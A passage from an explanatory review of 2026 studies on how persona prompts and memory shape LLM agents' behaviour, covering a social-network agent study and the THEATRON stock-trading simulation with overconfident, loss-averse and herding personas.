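The default agent averaged 91.9 words. From this and similar measures, Wilson and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the persona is the "dominant behavioral lever". But the persona files come close to specifying the result. The persona of the tersest agent, Oracle, included the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph." Oracle was also told never to ask questions, and it asked none. The most long-winded agent, Explainer, was told to explain everything fully and to use headings or numbered steps in long responses.

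The comparison therefore shows that agents follow instructions about length, but it doesn't establish that a persona generally outweighs a memory. The message that started each session also favoured the personas, because it reminded those agents every twenty minutes to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which is more often than most personas are reinforced.

The test of memory was also limited, because Wilson and colleagues switched memory on or off but never gave one agent another's memory. The agents without memory may not have started afresh each time, since the harness kept one continuous session per agent and summarised it when it grew too long. If it did this for the agents without memory too, much of their history would have stayed in the context after their files were deleted.

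Memory did seem to affect how many of Moltbook's communities an agent joined in with. Among independent agents, the one with memory took part in eight and the one without in five. Among cautious agents, the numbers were four and eleven. The interaction effect is

8 − 5 − 4 + 11 = 10 communities

which is larger than the total for the default agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that agents without memory don't become attached to familiar communities. That would explain the cautious pair but not the independent one, where the agent without memory explored less. With one agent in each condition, all four numbers could be accidents, for the same reason that a single run of a society can mislead.

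Later in the paper, Wilson and colleagues write that no layer of the configuration dominates in every respect. Their evidence fits this more modest conclusion much better than it fits the abstract. The conclusion is also consistent with the transplant results, since a persona can determine how long an agent's posts are while its memory determines who they are for.

A distinctive voice doesn't guarantee distinctive decisions either. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters that differed only in their personas and found that they sounded different but gave largely the same advice, though a sceptical character added more contingency plans. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), agents faced the same choices in different stories, and the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in their actions as the persona did. The personas that kept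 their effect across stories named something concrete to do. For example, "prefers conversation" made agents choose the action "talk".

### A persona over 102 trading days

Trading can test whether a persona keeps affecting decisions over a longer period. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had four models trade Apple and Tesla shares over 102 past trading days. Each day, the model read the price, the news and extracts from company filings, then chose to buy, hold or sell. The model had an overconfident, loss-averse or herding persona, or no persona. The team ran every combination five times.

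Writing out a persona in the prompt, with no further help, significantly changed the agents' actions in all 24 comparisons with runs that had no persona. Two rewordings of each persona usually changed behaviour less than switching to another persona did, which partly addresses the usual concern that results depend on how a prompt is worded.

Differences between personas can be consistent but crude. With the overconfident persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla every day in all five runs, whatever the news. GPT-5.4-mini's overconfident trader chose more varied actions but was less consistent. Its final returns on Tesla had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across five runs with the same news.

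Wang and colleagues measured how distinct the personas were by dividing the average difference between runs with different personas by the average difference between runs with the same persona. For example, if runs with different personas take different actions on 60% of days and runs with the same persona differ on 15%, the ratio is 4. If each persona only repeats a single action, runs with the same persona barely differ and the ratio becomes very large. An agent that ignores the market can therefore get a high ratio, so the team also checked how varied its actions were.

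The study cannot show whether personas or memories affect behaviour more. The only things a trader remembered from one day to the next were its previous action, the return on that action and its total return so far, so it had no long history that could conflict with its persona. A further experiment could give the herding trader a diary of times it had ignored the crowd and profited, then check whether it still followed the crowd.

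The personas that worked best again described concrete actions. The herding persona included instructions to buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Compared with having no persona, it increased the share of days on which traders followed the latest price movement by 32 to 67 percentage points. The loss-averse persona mostly described feelings about losing money. Wang and colleagues expected it to make traders hold more often after a loss than after a gain, but none of the eight comparisons showed a significant effect.

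This failure may be due to the word "hold". In the simulation, it meant staying out of the market for a day, so it was the safe choice after a loss. The prompt did not explain this, and to most investors, holding means keeping the shares they have. A model that read it that way would see holding after a loss as keeping a losing investment, which the persona was supposed to make it uncomfortable with. In five of the eight comparisons, the rate of holding after a loss minus the rate after a gain was indeed lower for loss-averse traders than for traders without a persona, although none of these differences was significant.
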